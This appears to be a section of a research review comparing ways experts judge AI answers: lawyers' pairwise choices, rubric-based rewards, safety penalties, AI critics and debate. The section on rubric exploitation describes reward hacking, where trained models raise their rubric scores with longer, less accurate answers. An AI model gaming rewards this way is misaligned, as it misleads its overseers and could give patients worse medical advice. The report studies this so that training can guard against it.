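Developers can also ask their existing experts for a different kind of judgment. An expert can choose between two answers, score each one against a rubric, do both, or judge with an AI assistant's help. In the most direct comparison of choices and rubrics, lawyers' choices matched the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. But the better answers in that study were also longer, which may explain much of the advantage of choices over rubric scores.

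### Lawyers' choices and rubric scores on the same tasks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, used 30 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had designed to represent work at large US law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels of quality, following instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take positions, and handling of ambiguity.

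Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the results. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either compared them in pairs or scored them against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
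| How often the higher-level answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after combining lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make individual lawyers' choices look more reliable than they were. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task. If each lawyer independently picks the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 choices will favor it about 93% of the time.

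Adding lawyers improves their combined choices if their errors are independent, but it helps less when they score answers with rubrics. More scores give a more precise estimate of what the criteria measure, but they won't help separate good answers from excellent ones if the criteria don't distinguish them. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, answers from different levels received the same number of points.

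### How much of the advantage came from length

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and "excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order much better than the lawyers did.

To test the role of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now chose it 43.7% of the time. The researchers separated the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q, with a simple model:

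before: 70.3% = 50% + Q + L

after: 43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. If both answers were equally long, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the lawyers did not rescore the lengthened answers with rubrics, so rubric scores may have depended on length too.

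An effect of length isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions. The new versions of the weaker answers may also have been better than the originals, since the model had more room for analysis. Still, the lawyers must have skimmed. In half the original pairs, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, those extra words alone take more than two minutes to read, longer than the median comparison took. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, which saved some rereading.

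More experienced lawyers did not agree with the intended order more often. Those with up to seven years in practice chose the higher-level answer about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so the difference is uncertain. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or less careful, or they may have valued something the instructions did not vary.

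### Why the intended quality is not correctness

Telling a model to write an "intermediate" answer doesn't change what it learned about the law in training. The three levels differed in what the model was told to write, and nobody checked whether the "excellent" answers contained fewer legal errors. Completeness and willingness to take positions also resemble the length and confidence that can make a wrong answer look right. If the model misstated a filing deadline at all three levels, a lawyer who picked the longest version would match the intended ranking and still approve the wrong deadline.

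The excellent answers may have contained more faults. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average). But it also deducted more points for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other shortcomings (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. If the deductions were fair, the rubric scores departed from the intended order partly because the excellent answers had more faults. But this can't explain most of the lawyers' results, because removing the lawyers' deductions raised the equivalent figure only from 57% to 63%.

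The study therefore doesn't settle whether pairwise preference is a good training signal. The lawyers' choices contained information that their rubric scores missed, but the study doesn't show whether that information reflected better legal content or longer answers. The researchers also didn't train a model on either kind of judgment.

### How a rubric becomes a training reward

With a rubric, an expert can specify in advance that the dose matters more than the explanation, and a language model can apply that standard to every answer during training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated one version of the reward as:

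reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question in their data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky.

Suppose a short answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why. A long answer works through the formula, discusses the blood results and warns about rapid correction, but then recommends all 780 mEq. With the weights from the training experiments, the rubric for this question would score them as follows:

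| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation and then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 0.3 | No | Yes |
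| Does not give the full dose without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.49** | **0.55** |

The long answer scores higher despite recommending five times the right dose. An answer that met every criterion would score 1, so training could still teach the model to give the right dose if it can write such an answer. But this rubric counts applying the formula as much as getting the dose right.

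### Results from training on rubrics

Rewards based on rubrics have produced better test results than rewards based on an AI judge's single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 23.9% after training on overall ratings, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians. The researchers did not test a reward based on pairwise preferences, so the results don't show that rubrics work better than pairwise preferences.

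AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', at 35.9%, when the model that wrote them was given a reference answer. Without one, they reached only 32.0%. Experts may therefore be more useful for checking reference answers than for writing every criterion. Yang and colleagues question whether this holds in fields such as law, where experts may dispute the reference answer.

HealthBench also grades answers to 5,000 conversations against about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, so a model trained on rubrics has been trained for this kind of test. In a separate experiment, rubric training improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training on overall ratings. This gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that correctness improved. PRBench applies expert-written rubrics to professional questions in law and finance, which could extend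 such training beyond medicine.

Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which using verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either type of reward alone.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics and had three stronger models check the training judge's decisions. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical answers, all three stronger models rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Often the answer had met only part of a criterion. In the bicarbonate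 example, a judge that credited the calculation without the reduced dose would raise the long answer's reward from 0.55 to 0.68.

A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share of wrongly credited criteria between 15% and 21%, but the rubrics were still incomplete. When the three stronger models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the starting model's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

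Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% depended on whether they made true claims or avoided something harmful. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be wrong. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%.

No doctors judged the trained model's answers, and the AI judges may have rated the answers less accurate partly because they were long. Even so, the answers contained more incorrect claims as they grew longer. The model's HealthBench score kept rising throughout this run, so higher HealthBench scores, including those reported by Gunjal and colleagues, may not mean better answers overall.

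One remedy is to put safety before everything else. For each safety violation, *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty at least as large as the highest score an answer can otherwise earn. A rule against giving the full dose of bicarbonate at once would therefore put the long answer below the short one. An AI model drafted the rubrics, and clinicians corrected samples of them.

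Training with this method improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 22.3% and its compliance with safety rules by 21.7% on a physician-labelled test. The test's rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics, so the test probably favoured the trained model. The penalty works only for dangers that someone has listed.

Other methods change the rubric to make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training starts.

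### Reversing choices that contradict safety scores

Experts can also provide both a choice and scores, so that developers can check one against the other. Elhassan and colleagues proposed this for the clinicians' preferences described earlier. When a clinician had preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reversed the choice. They then recalculated the ranking of models. Several models that were more cautious moved up, and some that were persuasive but clinically weaker moved down.

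The correction reverses only about 4% to 6% of fully scored comparisons, because clinicians rarely contradicted their own scores. Several models had nearly equal preference strengths, so a few reversals could easily change their order. The new order would not necessarily be safer, especially since the models had answered different questions.

The rule also fails when one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful. Whichever answer the clinician chooses, the other scores higher on one of the two criteria, so the rule as described always reverses the choice. Developers would have to decide which criterion takes priority, as *ProMedical* does by ranking safety first.

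Reversing choices doesn't break ties or fix errors the clinician missed, such as the overlooked kidney disease in the enoxaparin example. To catch those errors, developers would need a different clinician to do the scoring, or the same clinician to check the drug's label first.

### AI critics and debate

An AI assistant might point out the error instead. In 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported that OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. The researchers tested it on ChatGPT's programs after contractors had inserted subtle bugs into them. The critic caught more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some reviewers did not know the software libraries involved. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

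However, the critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques included more of these false alarms as well as more real bugs. Reviewers who worked with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone. They often deleted the critic's comments, so they weren't simply accepting what it wrote.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checking facts who saw an assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong. Showing them a debate, or only search results, neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored the extra material. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is similarly hard to help judges who can already see the answer from a system that is usually right.

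How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with AI reviewers checking 1,000 pieces of work, half of them flawed. Without a record of how the work was done, they miss seven flawed pieces and wrongly reject 195 sound ones. With a detailed record, they miss none but wrongly reject 300. The record is worth having only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm (105 extra false alarms divided by seven avoided misses). It is therefore worth having when the error could be a fatal dose, but not when it is an awkward variable name.

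Debate works better in some settings than those fact-checkers' results suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Non-expert judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one claim and judges could question it, their accuracy did not improve.

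Accuracy started low because the researchers had chosen topics on which about half the judges began with a mistaken belief. Judging by the percentages, 92 people probably judged the debates. If so, the final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68% and may be no better than chance. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, so debate may work best with several judges. AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall.

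None of these experiments gave critiques or debates to doctors or lawyers acting as raters. A pharmacist might immediately dismiss a false alarm about a familiar drug, or might trust a confident critic as readily as the fact-checkers trusted their assistant. The code reviews are the closest evidence on qualified raters, but a programmer can settle a disputed criticism by running the code, whereas a lawyer may have to spend an hour reading cases.

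### What each method needs

| Method | Demand on experts' time | What it depends on | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Low; about two minutes in the legal study | Experts who notice the important difference | Mistakes in the longer or clearer answer |
| Choice checked against safety scores | Higher, because experts also score both answers | Experts who recognise unsafe advice | Errors missed in both the choice and the scores |
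| Rubric | High at first, then low if an AI judge applies it | A standard that experts can write down in advance | Anything the criteria omit or the judge wrongly credits |
| AI critic | High if experts verify each criticism | An assistant that finds real errors without inventing many | Errors that the critic misses or persuades experts to ignore |
| Debate | Moderate; experts read both sides | Debaters that can expose each other's mistakes | False claims that neither side refutes convincingly |

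None of these studies compared a new feedback method with spending the same money on more experts. More experts can correct for unrelated mistakes but not for a shared preference for longer answers, so the better investment depends on which problem the current experts have.

For the enoxaparin question, a pharmacist could write a criterion that requires the reduced dose and counts the standard dose as a safety violation. An AI judge could then apply it to thousands of answers. The question about the aunt's promise to her nephew has no settled answer, so a rubric could check the account of *Hamer v. Sidway* and lawyers could compare the arguments. For a long contract, a critic could direct a lawyer to particular clauses, but someone would still need to check a sample of the clauses it did not mention.
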